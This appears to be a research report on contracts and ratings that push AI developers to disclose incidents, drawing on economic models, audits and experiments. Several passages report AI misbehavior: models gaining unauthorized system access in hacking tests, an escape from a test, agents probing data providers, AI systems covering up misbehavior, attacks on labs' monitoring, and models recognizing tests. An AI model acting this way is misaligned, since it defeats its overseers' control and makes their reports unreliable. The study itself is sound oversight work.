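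An agency could therefore stop using a dangerous developer without discouraging reports. But the agency might find the payment hard to defend after a serious incident, and the developer would need to trust the agency to pay. The contract should also let the agency recover the payment if it later discovers that the developer hid something.

### When a report might be an excuse

A chapter of *Essays on Dynamic Incentives* (Zhang 2022), written with Taylor, Westerfield and Feng, covers a related problem. A contractor works on a project that suffers unavoidable setbacks, which only the contractor sees. A contractor who has been idle can blame the delay on a setback that never happened or put off reporting a real one.

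The sponsor offers a reward for completion and a flexible deadline. If the contractor reports a setback late in the project, the sponsor chooses at random between canceling the project and extending it. Suppose a contractor has two months left and needs six to recover from a setback. Contractors would invent setbacks to get more time if the sponsor always granted the extension, and would hide real ones and use up the two months if it always canceled. If the sponsor instead grants the six months with a one-in-three chance, that chance is worth about the same to the contractor as two certain months, so the contractor gains nothing by inventing or hiding a setback.

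This makes reporting honest even though some honest reports end the project. But an agency would struggle to tell a developer, or the public, that it had drawn lots to decide whether to keep using a model. If the sponsor does not commit to randomizing, it ends up giving the contractor more time.

### When the principal makes no promises

In another chapter, Zhang studies a relationship with no binding contract, like that between a driver and a car insurer. An agent suffers losses at random and can report them or cover them privately. Honest agents have fewer losses and report them all, while others decide strategically what to report. The principal wants to keep only honest agents but can judge agents only by how often they report losses.

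A strategic agent with a good reputation reports every loss, and the principal tolerates this. Each report damages the agent's reputation. Once its reputation is low, the principal sometimes ends the relationship after a report, so the agent begins to hide losses, and it hides more as its reputation worsens. A principal that relies on a count of reported losses therefore gets the least information from the agents it has most reason to worry about.

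In the model, the principal does as well on average despite this concealment as it would if every agent disclosed everything, because an agent who hides a loss also pays for it, like a driver who settles privately after a crash. But an AI developer that hides an incident may leave the victim to bear the damage, so the agency and the public have more to lose from concealment.

### How much does concealment cost the principal?

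Hidden information may reduce the principal's payoff only slightly. *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (Li, 2026) studies a scientist hired to develop a drug that may be promising. Everyone can see whether the drug succeeds, but only the scientist sees early findings that show it is promising.

In Li's example, the drug has a 75 percent chance of being promising. Each period of work costs the scientist 1 and has a 50 percent chance of producing a success worth 8 if the drug is promising, or a 10 percent chance if it isn't. If the firm could see the findings, it would offer a bonus of 3.68 for success before a finding that the drug is promising and 2 afterward, because a scientist who knows success is likely will work for less. If the findings were private, the scientist would hide such a finding to keep the higher bonus.

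Li proves that the firm can do no better than to ignore reports and announce a schedule of bonuses in advance. In the example, it pays 3.57, 3.61 and 3.68 for success in the first three periods, and 2 after that. By the model's formulas, concealment then costs the firm less than 0.1 percent of its expected profit. In general, concealment reduces the firm's profit only if the firm, when it can see findings, would pay a scientist who has none to work for more than two periods. Otherwise, the firm can make up the difference by lowering the first bonus.

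Making findings impossible to fake doesn't help the firm, because the scientist can still hide them. Tamper-resistant logs have the same limit. Li also finds that if the firm can't commit to a bonus, the scientist may never report anything, because the firm would cut the bonus as soon as it learned of a finding.

Bad news can be even less of a problem in this model. Suppose a finding proves that the drug isn't promising, and such findings are common enough that silence is reassuring. At the example's starting odds, a bonus of 2.5 is just enough to keep an uninformed scientist working. A scientist with bad news expects only 0.25 from the same bonus, which doesn't cover a cost of 1, so the scientist stops working. The firm wants this, so it loses nothing by not seeing the finding. An AI developer with bad news has the opposite incentive, because it can earn money by continuing to sell its AI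 model.

### How a customer's right to leave can destroy incentives

A principal that can leave at any time may undermine its own contract. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) studies a provider that promises a client a good model but can secretly run a cheaper one. The client sees only whether each task succeeds.

In their two-task example, the good model succeeds 75 percent of the time and the cheap model 25 percent. Suppose the good model costs $100 per task and the cheap one is free. The client pays only if every task so far has succeeded, and the total is $200 if the contract ends after one task or $400 if it ends after two. These amounts are just enough to make the good model worthwhile if both sides know when the contract will end.

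Now suppose the client leaves after the first success and tries a second task only if the first fails. With the good model, the provider has a 75 percent chance of making $100 and a 25 percent chance of losing $200, because success on the second task earns nothing after a failure on the first. Its average profit is $25. With the cheap model, it has a 25 percent chance of collecting $200, for an average profit of $50.

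Theorem 1 in the paper gives a contract that works regardless of how the client decides to leave. In this example, the client pays $400 on leaving if at least half of the tasks succeeded, and nothing otherwise.

| When the client leaves | Original contract: good model | Original contract: cheap model | Repaired contract: good model | Repaired contract: cheap model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one task | $50 | $50 | $200 | $100 |
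| After two tasks | $25 | $25 | $175 | $175 |
| After the first success, or after two tasks | $25 | $50 | $250 | $175 |

The client still pays at most $400, but it pays more on average. A client that always stays for two tasks would pay the good provider $375 on average instead of $225, so the freedom to leave is expensive.

Paying a fee for each success doesn't solve the problem either. On one set of software tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 61 percent of the time and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50 percent, but Opus cost more than three times as much to run. A client that leaves after its first success pays one fee whichever model the provider uses, so the provider earns more with the cheaper model, however high the fee. Pay that depends only on time also fails, as fixed pay did for disclosure.

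The model concerns hidden action and does not include disclosure. But a renewal contract has a similar weakness if the customer can leave for any reason, because the customer can then cancel after an honest report. The contract would have to limit when the customer can leave or, as in Roger's model, require a payment when the customer leaves.

### The models compared

In every model below that produces full disclosure, the principal can commit to its terms and can either audit the agent or see some result for itself.

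| Model | What the agent hides | Can the agent fake it? | What ends the relationship? | Is disclosure full? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and Trigilia | Earnings, and evidence of bad luck | Earnings yes, evidence no | Repeated bad results without evidence | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues, 2016 | An environmental hazard | Not the concern; the firm may stay silent | Nothing; the regulator uses fines | Yes |
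| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | A problem that needs repair | It can pay to evade audits | Nothing; the principal uses penalties | Yes |
| Roger | A project's results | Yes | A discovered lie, or poor results honestly reported | Yes |
| Zhang, project setbacks | Setbacks and idleness | Yes | A late setback, at random | Yes |
| Zhang, concealed losses | Losses | No | A reported loss, at random, when reputation is low | Only while reputation is high |
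| Li | A promising finding | Yes, but preventing this doesn't help | Success, or too long without a finding | Not needed, since pay ignores reports |
| Velasevic and colleagues | Which AI model it runs | Not applicable | The client's decision to leave, at any time | No disclosure; the client judges by results |

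## Can disclosure be rated accurately enough?

A rater can probably tell whether a developer reports its minor incidents and those that outsiders notice. It is much harder to tell whether the developer is hiding a severe incident that left no trace outside the company, and those are the incidents for which a renewal contract is most needed. No major published rating of AI developers measures how completely they report. A developer that might fail the rating despite reporting everything also has less reason to report, so rating mistakes make the contract more expensive.

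### The missing denominator

A developer's completeness is the number of incidents it reported divided by the number it knew about. The rater sees the first number but not the second, so a developer that reports three incidents could deserve a score of 100 percent or 10 percent.

The number of incidents that happened may be larger still. On 30 July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to other organizations' systems during hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed some relevant transcripts, which the company found in August while assembling files for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January. By this account, Anthropic's July disclosure included every incident it knew of at the time, but only three of the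 four that had happened.

The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for a Claude model to review, and the review found no other cases as severe as the first four. Few outside raters could run a search that large. But Anthropic chose the transcripts, used its own model to read them and decided what counted as severe, so a rater would have to repeat some of the work or trust the result.

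A rater can estimate what share of its incidents a developer has reported without knowing how many occurred. The rater collects incidents from an independent source and checks how many the developer had already reported. If an auditor finds eight incidents and the developer had reported six of them, the estimate is 75 percent.

Rating a developer's disclosure by the incidents an auditor finds works only if those incidents are typical of the rest. They usually won't be, because developers are most willing to report what somebody else would discover anyway. Suppose a developer knows of 20 incidents, ten of which outsiders can see, and it reports nine of those ten and two of the others. It has reported 55 percent of its incidents, but a rater that relies on outside discovery checks only the visible ten and gives it 90 percent.

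### Where the evidence could come from

**Audits of logs** have the broadest coverage, but auditors can't count incidents that evade the developer's monitoring. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, later tested OpenAI's monitoring in the same way, with similar results. METR also warned in October that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehavior.

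**Whistleblowers** can reveal what a company deliberately kept out of its logs. But of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblower policy, and reviewers criticized Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. People who do speak out may describe problems that a rater can't convert into a number of hidden incidents. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports and resigned in October 2026. His main complaint was about safety culture.

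**Customers** notice when a released model harms them, and Europe's Code of Practice requires developers to give customers and third parties a clear way to report incidents. But customers don't see internal tests, where the Hugging Face attack began.

Outside discovery also misses some incidents. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, describe an independent laboratory that found AI agents probing public data providers for security weaknesses as early as March 2026, after ordinary requests for data had failed. Their study covers 18 incidents, and they caution that the record contains only what companies disclosed or somebody observed. It therefore can't show how common such incidents are.

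**Planted tests** are the only one of these methods in which the rater knows how many incidents there were to report. The rater stages harmless incidents, for example by luring an agent to a decoy server, and checks whether the developer reports them. A small number of tests proves little. If ten incidents are planted, a developer that reports only three quarters of its incidents still has about a 6 percent chance of reporting all ten. When a developer doesn't report a planted incident, the rater also can't tell whether the developer hid it or never noticed it.

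The more serious limitation is that nobody can safely stage a catastrophe, so planted tests measure candor only about minor incidents. The developer might also recognize the tests. OpenAI has a similar problem when testing AI models, which are getting better at spotting artificial environments. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that did better on one such test still tended to behave better in real use. If the same is true of companies, planted tests could help rank developers, but they wouldn't show what share of incidents each one hides.

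### What rating errors cost

A careful and honest developer can look dishonest. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of the classifiers it uses to screen for dangerous content. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) says the company had not noticed the gap earlier. A rater that found the gap first might have concluded that Anthropic was hiding it.

Let *f* be the chance that an honest developer fails the rating in any year, and let *q* now be the chance that a developer hiding an incident fails it. The renewal condition changes much as it did when an honest report could end the contract. The developer reports if

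*c* ≤ (*q* − *f*)*δV*, where *V* = (*R* − *pc*)/(1 − *δ*(1 − *f*)).

With the numbers from the running example, the smallest yearly profit that makes reporting worthwhile, in units of $100,000, is:

| Chance that an honest developer fails | Profit needed if *q* = 0.5 | Profit needed if *q* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 | 13.1 |
| 0.01 | 4.5 | 15.5 |
| 0.05 | 5.6 | 34.2 |
| 0.1 | 7.3 | No profit is enough |
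| 0.2 | 12.4 | No profit is enough |

A false accusation rate of 5 percent raises the necessary profit by about a third when concealment is fairly easy to discover, and more than doubles it when concealment is hard to discover. A rater looking for well-hidden incidents therefore has to be especially careful to avoid false accusations, although the evidence in such cases is likely to be the weakest.

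Rating errors are worse than an equal risk that an honest report ends the contract, because a rater can make a mistake in any year. The risk from an honest report arose only in years with an incident, so at 10 percent it raised the necessary profit only to 5.3. With a rating error rate of 5 percent, an honest developer has a 40 percent chance of losing the contract by mistake within ten years.

### Choosing a pass mark

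A strict rater fails more developers that hide incidents, but also more that don't. The best pass mark depends on how quickly one kind of error grows as the other shrinks. Here is one possible set of choices:

| Pass mark | Chance that an honest developer fails | Chance that a hiding developer fails | Profit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very lenient | 0.01 | 0.2 | 8.4 |
| Moderate | 0.05 | 0.5 | 5.6 |
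| Strict | 0.15 | 0.7 | 6.7 |
| Very strict | 0.3 | 0.85 | 9.5 |

In this example, the moderate pass mark is cheaper than the two strict ones because an honest developer keeps the contract for longer. The strict marks have the widest gap between honest and dishonest developers' failure rates, 0.55, so it would be a mistake for the agency to choose the mark that best separates the two groups.

An agency could also order a second review before ending a contract. If the second review is independent but no more accurate than the first, and a developer must fail both, the chance of a wrongful failure drops from 0.05 to 0.0025. But the chance of catching concealment also drops, from 0.5 to 0.25, and the necessary profit rises from 5.6 to 6.6. The second review therefore has to be more accurate than the first. If it confirmed 90 percent of the correct findings and only 10 percent of the mistaken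 ones, the necessary profit would fall to 4.6. So it would make sense to use a cheap check on every developer and thoroughly investigate those who fail it.

### Ratings that already exist

The July 2026 AI Safety Index gave Anthropic a B+ for information sharing, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, Meta a D+, and the other five developers a D or D−. But only one of the ten indicators behind this grade covers the reporting of serious incidents. Others include whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models, whether it answered the index's survey, and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. The reviewers were free to choose how much weight to give each indicator.

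OpenAI received its B− after telling the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of an incident. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the grade could not reflect the escape that an OpenAI team saw in late May, which the company didn't disclose until August. The institute acknowledges it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. If an agency based renewal on this grade, *q* would be close to zero for any incident that hadn't already become public, and no profit would be high enough to get a company to report one.

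*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 developers on how much they publish about their models, including training data and environmental impact. The average was 40 out of 100, which Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) calls a significant fall from the year before. Seven of the companies submitted their own transparency reports, and the index team prepared reports for the other six (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025).

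This index measures general openness, so renewal couldn't rest on it either. But its team sets the questions in advance, so it knows how many there are and which ones a company leaves blank. An agency could likewise ask each developer the same questions every quarter, such as whether any agent had reached the internet from a closed test, and have an executive sign the answers. A developer with something to hide would then have to lie in writing, which is riskier than staying silent. However, the agency would have to think of the right questions before the incident happens.

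Accounting researchers have used ratings from committees of financial analysts, who graded large American companies on how informative their disclosures were. Lang and Lundholm (1993), in *Cross-Sectional Determinants of Analyst Ratings of Corporate Disclosures*, found higher ratings at larger companies and at those that were performing well. Successful companies may disclose more, or analysts may think better of everything a successful company does. If raters of AI developers had this bias, they would mark down a developer for having incidents, even if it had reported every one. The analysts also judged how useful the information was to investors, and had no way of knowing what a company had left out.

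### What a rater learns from withheld material

METR's work at Anthropic shows how much a rating can depend on access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked from the internal version of a report that Anthropic had published in August. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, though mainly because Anthropic's models had limited abilities. But even at 186 pages, the public version left out examples that led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

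METR had deeper access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, because Anthropic shared a private version of the report and a large amount of other data. METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but disagreed with Anthropic on another point, finding it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected AI to speed up research substantially. The team found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025.

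Neither review rated how completely Anthropic reports incidents, but they suggest that a rater who sees only public documents will tend to be too generous, since a company is more likely to withhold what makes it look bad.

The terms of access also matter, because if the developer could block a bad rating, the agency would learn of concealment only when the developer allowed it to. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it, although it made no redactions. In November it could redact only non-public information, and METR had the right to say whether it had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material. A renewal contract would need at least the November terms. It could also let the rater show the agency everything, even if the public sees only a summary.

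### How a developer could game the rating

The easiest way to inflate a disclosure rating is to offset a serious omission with trivial reports. If the score is the share of known incidents reported, a developer that knows of one severe incident and nine minor ones could report only the minor ones and score 90 percent. If it then added 90 trivial events, such as brief software errors, it would score 99 percent. Giving the severe incident ten times the weight of a minor one lowers the score to 47 percent without the trivial reports, but only to 91 percent with them. A better rule is to rate each level of severity separately, so that no number of minor reports can make up for an unreported severe incident.

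The developer could then call the severe incident minor, or define "incident" in a way that excludes it. Legal definitions of an incident already leave out most near misses, and the AI Safety Index's reviewers accused Meta of narrowing the range of risks covered by its safety framework. The agency should therefore write the definitions itself. It could also require a list of every event the developer considered reporting but decided not to. Auditors could check a sample of those decisions, which would be much quicker than searching millions of transcripts.

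The hardest kind of gaming to prevent is choosing not to look for incidents, because a developer that knows of none can truthfully claim to have reported them all. If Anthropic had stopped after its first 141,000 transcripts, it would have scored three out of three, but it looked further and had to admit that it had missed one. Penalizing that late report would give every developer a reason to stop early, so the contract should treat late discoveries much more leniently than concealment if the developer reports them promptly. The rater also needs to grade separately how well the developer looks for incidents, and planted tests and minimum monitoring standards could support that grade.

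### Where to send the auditors

Audits are expensive, so the agency must choose which reports to check. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies a principal that announces in advance how often it will audit each kind of claim. Claimants then choose whichever response in their own interest is worst for the principal. Those whose gain from telling the truth is below a certain threshold lie, and the rest are honest. The principal can move this threshold by auditing the most rewarding claims more often.

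For example, an insurer might give a developer a rebate of $1 million for a year with no incidents, $600,000 for a year with only minor ones and $200,000 for a year with a severe one. The penalty for a false claim is twice the rebate claimed. A developer with a severe incident can get $200,000 by telling the truth, so the insurer has to audit often enough that a lie is worth no more than that on average. This requires auditing 40 percent of claims of no incidents, 33 percent of claims of only minor incidents and no admissions of a severe one, the same order of priority as in Kaplow and Shavell's model. If the penalty were three times the rebate, the insurer could lower the first two rates to 27 and 22 percent. Das and colleagues prove that higher penalties and cheaper audits never make the principal (here, the insurer) worse off.

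They also find that, under certain assumptions, the principal gains nothing by waiting to see the reports before setting the audit rates. One assumption is that there are too many people for any one of them to affect the overall pattern. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, so an agency might do better by setting audit rates after seeing their reports. Audits in this model always detect a lie, whereas an audit of an AI developer could easily miss one.

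An agency can't replace inspections by tying pay to results. Fallah and Jordan (2023), in *Contract Design With Safety Inspections*, consider a company that receives a share of the value it produces and gets nothing if its product causes harm. If safety measures cost $1 million and the company's best work is worth $20 million, no share is large enough to make the company take them when the chance of harm without them is below 5 percent. Their model concerns hidden action, but the same reasoning applies to incidents that rarely come to light.

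Fallah and Jordan also show that a principal with a limited number of inspectors may ignore the companies that take the most work to inspect, even if those companies are no safer than the others. A developer could therefore escape scrutiny by making its logs hard to read. To prevent this, the contract could specify the format of the logs or make the developer pay for the extra work.

Reports from outsiders are cheaper than inspections, but rivals might make them up. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, ran simulations in which AI agents competed and could report each other for breaking the rules. At first, every reported agent was removed. Researchers had trained half of the agents on bad advice or insecure code unrelated to the simulations. These "bad" agents filed false reports to get rid of competitors, and in two of the three environments the good agents disappeared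 nearly as fast as the bad ones. In the third, where all the agents fished from the same lake, the bad agents' reports were mostly accurate, because they too gained from stopping others from overfishing.

Ye and Steinhardt then gave each agent a reliability score based on its whole record, with penalties that grew for repeated false reports. The best version removed as many bad agents as the original rule but only half as many good ones. If an agency could cut its rate of wrongful failures from 10 percent to 5 percent in this way, the necessary profit would fall from 7.3 to 5.6.

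Companies may not behave like these agents, and no single version worked best in every setting. The simulations also relied on another AI model to decide which reports were false. An agency can check a customer's complaint against the customer's records, but an accusation about what happened inside a developer's test environment is much harder to verify.

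## What happens when disclosure incentives are tried?

No published experiment appears to have tied a contract's renewal to a disclosure rating and compared the result with fixed pay, but researchers have tested parts of this idea separately. In lab experiments, people often hide bad news because others aren't suspicious enough of silence, and they work harder when poor work could end a valuable relationship. Government programs that reduce penalties for those who report problems have attracted many reports, mostly about less serious problems. None of these studies observed an AI developer deciding whether to disclose an incident.

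### The closest experiments

The experiment most similar to a renewal contract is a laboratory market in which customers could leave badly rated firms. Fatas, Morales and Sonntag (2020), in *Empowering consumers to reduce corporate tax avoidance*, had participants act as firms and consumers trading identical products. Each firm decided how much tax to pay, and consumers saw a rating based on its choice. Consumers boycotted firms that avoided tax, even though doing so cost them money. Firms anticipated the boycotts and paid more tax, but they also raised their prices.

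When firms could choose whether to show their rating, the improvement disappeared in large markets. An agency that wants a disclosure rating to influence developers should therefore not let them choose whether to publish it. However, a rater can count the tax a firm has paid but has to estimate how many incidents a developer has hidden. The experiment shows that a rating can change behavior when customers act on it, but it doesn't show whether a much less accurate rating would do the same.

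*Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) concerns advisers who gain by giving bad advice. Requiring them to reveal this conflict of interest can make their advice more biased in one-off dealings. In the experiments, advisers who built up a reputation gave little self-serving advice even without this requirement, as long as the people they advised used the information about their past conduct. Similarly, a disclosure rating would have no effect if the agency that collected it renewed every contract anyway.

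### How people interpret silence

Developers on fixed pay would disclose everything if buyers always assumed the worst about silence and the other conditions for unraveling held. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a simple game. One player, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The other then guessed the number. The guesser earned more for an accurate guess, and the sender earned more for a high one.

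Senders revealed high numbers and withheld low ones, although in theory every sender with a number above 1 should reveal it. When a sender said nothing, many guessers were not skeptical enough and guessed too high. Senders had predicted these guesses accurately on average, and those who expected higher guesses withheld more.

Buyers of AI models who made the same mistake would overpay the developers with the worst records. Developers with experienced sales teams may predict their customers' reactions at least as well as the senders did.

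The excess trust appeared when players did not get repeated feedback. Guessers who regularly learn what silent senders were hiding can correct their mistakes. A buyer of AI models seldom gets this feedback because it may never learn which incidents a silent developer hid. This is a reason to specify the consequences of silence in the contract, as the theory recommends. However, a large agency with professional buyers may be more skeptical than the players in this game.

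Buyers also need to make good use of what developers reveal. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) set up a small market in which participants could delegate decisions to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. They worked on three kinds of task, including spotting fake hotel reviews, over ten rounds. Some participants saw no information about the systems' quality, while others saw each system's accuracy but not the quality of its data. Another group saw both measures in a market with many poor systems.

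Participants who saw no information about the systems used AI too little when poor systems were rare and too much when they were common. Seeing only the systems' accuracy helped participants avoid most of the poor ones, but did not change how often they used AI overall. The benefit was large enough to offset a doubling of the number of poor systems in the market. If customers of AI developers react the same way, disclosure will mostly move sales from developers with bad records to those with good ones, so developers with the most to disclose will lose the most from disclosing.

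Participants who saw both measures were still too cautious. They delegated only about 58 percent of their decisions to systems that would have been right 90 percent of the time, and earned around 20 percent less than they would have by delegating everything. An agency could also overreact to an honest report, which weakens the incentive to disclose if a report can end the contract. Erlei and colleagues decided what the participants would see, so their experiment did not test whether developers would volunteer the information.

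### Fixed wages when accidents harm others

Fixed wages performed badly in an experiment where one firm's accident hurt its competitors, but wages that depended on accidents did no better by themselves. Cason, Friesen and Gangadharan (2020) ran the experiment for 15 periods with 184 undergraduates and reported it in *Inter-firm social dilemmas with agency risk*. In three of its four versions, each principal hired an agent, who chose an effort level from 0 to 10 and paid one experimental dollar per unit. The principal saw whether an accident happened but never saw the effort.

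Each principal had revenue of 35 and belonged to a group of four, and any accident in the group cost each member 15. The chance of an accident fell from 90 percent at zero effort to 13 percent at maximum effort. A principal who cared only about her own firm would want an effort of 3, but the group would do best at 8.

The versions differed in how principals could pay. In one, they set a fixed wage and could add a voluntary bonus after seeing the result. In another, they committed to one wage for a period with an accident and another for a period without. A third version allowed both methods. In the fourth, there were no agents, and principals chose the effort themselves. These are the averages for periods 5 to 14:

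| Version | Effort | Choices of zero effort | Accident rate | Earnings per firm | Extra pay for avoiding an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 4.4 | 2% | 27% | 14.6 | Not applicable |
| Fixed wage, voluntary bonus | 3.2 | 23% | 44% | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Wage depends on accidents | 2.9 | 29% | 49% | 2.9 | 6.4 |
| Wage depends on accidents, voluntary bonus | 3.9 | 10% | 35% | 9.9 | 11.2 |

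The last column suggests an explanation. An agent interested only in money would choose an effort of 3 only if avoiding an accident earned them about 12 extra. Principals came close to this amount only when they could use both methods. Cason and colleagues think the voluntary bonus helped principals manage risk, because they could see how many accidents the other firms had before deciding how much they could afford to pay.

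The evidence against fixed pay is indirect, because the fixed-wage version of the experiment also allowed bonuses, so nobody worked for a wage that was certain to stay the same. Some comparisons are also uncertain because each version had only six or seven groups. Agents worked harder under the combined contract than when wages depended on accidents without a bonus, but the difference was not statistically significant in the simplest test. The difference in accident rates was more convincing.

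The bonuses also show why commitment matters. In the fixed-wage version, principals suggested an average bonus of 12.65 but paid only 5.00 after a period without an accident and 1.59 after a period with one. They also paid about 1.7 less for each accident at another firm, even though their own agent couldn't have prevented it. An agency with the same discretion might reduce a developer's bonus because of another company's scandal, and a developer that expected this would have less reason to report anything.

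Pay that depends on results has worked better in other experiments. Hoppe and Schmitz (2018), in *Hidden Action and Outcome Contractibility*, studied 754 participants who negotiated their own contracts for a single transaction. When the contract could depend on the outcome, most pairs overcame the problem of hidden effort. In Cason and colleagues' experiment, agents had to accept whatever the principal offered, and accidents at other firms limited what the principal could afford. Either difference might explain why conditional wages did so poorly in that experiment.

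Both experiments concern effort. Everyone learned whether an accident had happened, so there was nothing to disclose. An agency that copied the conditional wage would pay a developer less after each reported incident, which would discourage reporting. The results are more useful for working out how to keep a developer careful once it has agreed to report everything.

### The threat of ending a relationship

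The best laboratory evidence for renewal comes from markets where no court enforces the quality of work. In *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions* (Brown, Falk and Fehr, 2004), buyers and sellers formed long relationships without being told to. Buyers punished poor quality by ending the relationship, which had a powerful effect. In the successful relationships, quality was high and the buyer shared the gains generously.

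That market had more workers than jobs, so losing a job was costly. An AI developer with many potential customers is in a stronger position. In *Competition and Relational Contracts*, Brown, Falk and Fehr (2008) reversed the conditions, with ten firms competing for seven workers. They ran 15 sessions with 255 students, divided equally among three versions of the market.

In each of 15 periods, firms offered a wage and asked for a level of effort from 1 to 10. Once a worker accepted, the firm had to pay the wage, but in the main version the worker could choose any level of effort. The firm earned 10 times the worker's effort, minus the wage. Every participant had a permanent identification number, so a firm could make another offer to a worker who had done well and avoid one who had not.

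According to standard theory, none of this should help. Everybody knew which period was the last, so effort should be minimal from the start, just as disclosure can fail from the first year of a contract with a known end date.

The workers did much better than that, keeping their effort high for most of the experiment and reducing it sharply only near the end. In a second version, participants got new identification numbers every period, so nobody could recognize a past partner. Effort was much lower, and it did not drop at the end because there were no relationships to lose. The comparison is strong evidence that the prospect of continuing a relationship caused the extra effort. One possible explanation is that some people are naturally fair, which gives selfish people a reason to imitate them until too few periods remain to make it worthwhile.

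The threat worked even though workers could leave a firm at any time and find another job. A worker who made the maximum effort was almost certain to receive another high offer from the same firm, while other firms tended to offer lower wages. Brown and colleagues suggest that those firms offered less because they expected less effort from workers who had changed jobs. Long relationships were much rarer in the third version, where the agreed effort was compulsory, so people apparently formed them to enforce agreements and not for convenience.

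This weakens the objection that the threat of non-renewal won't work on a developer that can easily find new customers. The developer still has something to lose if those customers would offer worse terms. But the threat probably works only if the contract pays well. Workers in this market switched firms more often and earned higher wages than workers in the market where jobs were scarce, although overall performance was no worse.

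The experiments differ from AI incidents mainly in that the firms always knew how much effort they had received (*q* = 1 in the renewal condition), whereas an agency may discover few of the incidents a developer hides. The experiments support the claim that people respond to the threat of losing future business, but they don't test whether the threat still works when the principal usually can't see what the agent has done.

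### Pilots who report their own mistakes

Aviation has the best-known system for encouraging people to report their own errors. In December 1974, a TWA crew misunderstood an approach clearance and flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

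The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting program the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA took over the collection of reports. NASA removes identifying details before it shares what it learns. The program, now called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has collected more than two million.

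A pilot who breaks a rule can avoid a fine or suspension by filing a report within ten days, though the FAA can still record the violation. The violation must be inadvertent and must not involve a crime or an accident, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. The waiver therefore covers near misses and honest mistakes but not the most serious events.

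NASA itself warns that the reports can't show how often a problem occurs, because people choose whether to send them. A pilot who thinks a controller noticed the error has more reason to file than one who thinks nobody saw it. Many reports come in, but nobody knows what share of all errors they cover. Flying has also become much safer since the 1970s for many reasons, including better aircraft and training, so it is hard to isolate the reporting system's effect.

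Aviation also makes reporting less risky, whereas a renewal contract penalizes concealment. An airline pilot can remain anonymous among many thousands, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, so a description of an unusual incident could easily reveal which one was responsible. An agency deciding whether to renew a contract also has to know whose reports it is judging. The neutral recipient would be the easiest part of the aviation system to transfer. A developer might report near misses to a body that can't punish it, and that body could then tell the agency how complete the reports were.

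### Polluters who confess

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. An EPA penalty has one part that recovers what the company saved by breaking the rule and a second, punitive part based on how serious the violation was. Under the 2000 version of the policy, a company that meets nine conditions does not pay the punitive part. If it meets all of them except finding the violation through a systematic audit, the EPA reduces the punitive part by 75 percent.

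To get a reduced penalty from the EPA, a company has to report a violation within 21 days of discovering it. The EPA excludes repeat violations, violations that caused serious actual harm, and those that the government or an outsider was already likely to find. The last exclusion follows the economic theory of reduced penalties, under which discounts should be larger for information the authority doesn't already have.

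By late 1999, about 670 organizations had disclosed violations at more than 2,700 facilities. These totals can mislead readers about how much the policy uncovered. One telephone company, GTE, reported about 600 violations at 314 facilities, most of them for missing notifications and spill-prevention plans.

Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared disclosed violations with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The typical disclosed violation was relatively minor. We would expect this from the renewal condition, since a company reports only what it can admit without much harm to itself. The comparison isn't conclusive, because inspectors look for serious violations and the policy excludes some of the worst cases. But a disclosure contract that excluded harmful incidents from its protection would probably also get reports of mostly minor incidents.

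Enforcement seems to matter as much as leniency. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently subjected them to enforcement measures. A recent inspection may have convinced managers that the EPA would find the problem anyway, or led them to look for problems they hadn't known about. The regulator may also have chosen to inspect facilities with more violations to disclose. For an AI developer, the equivalent of an inspection would be an audit or a planted test.

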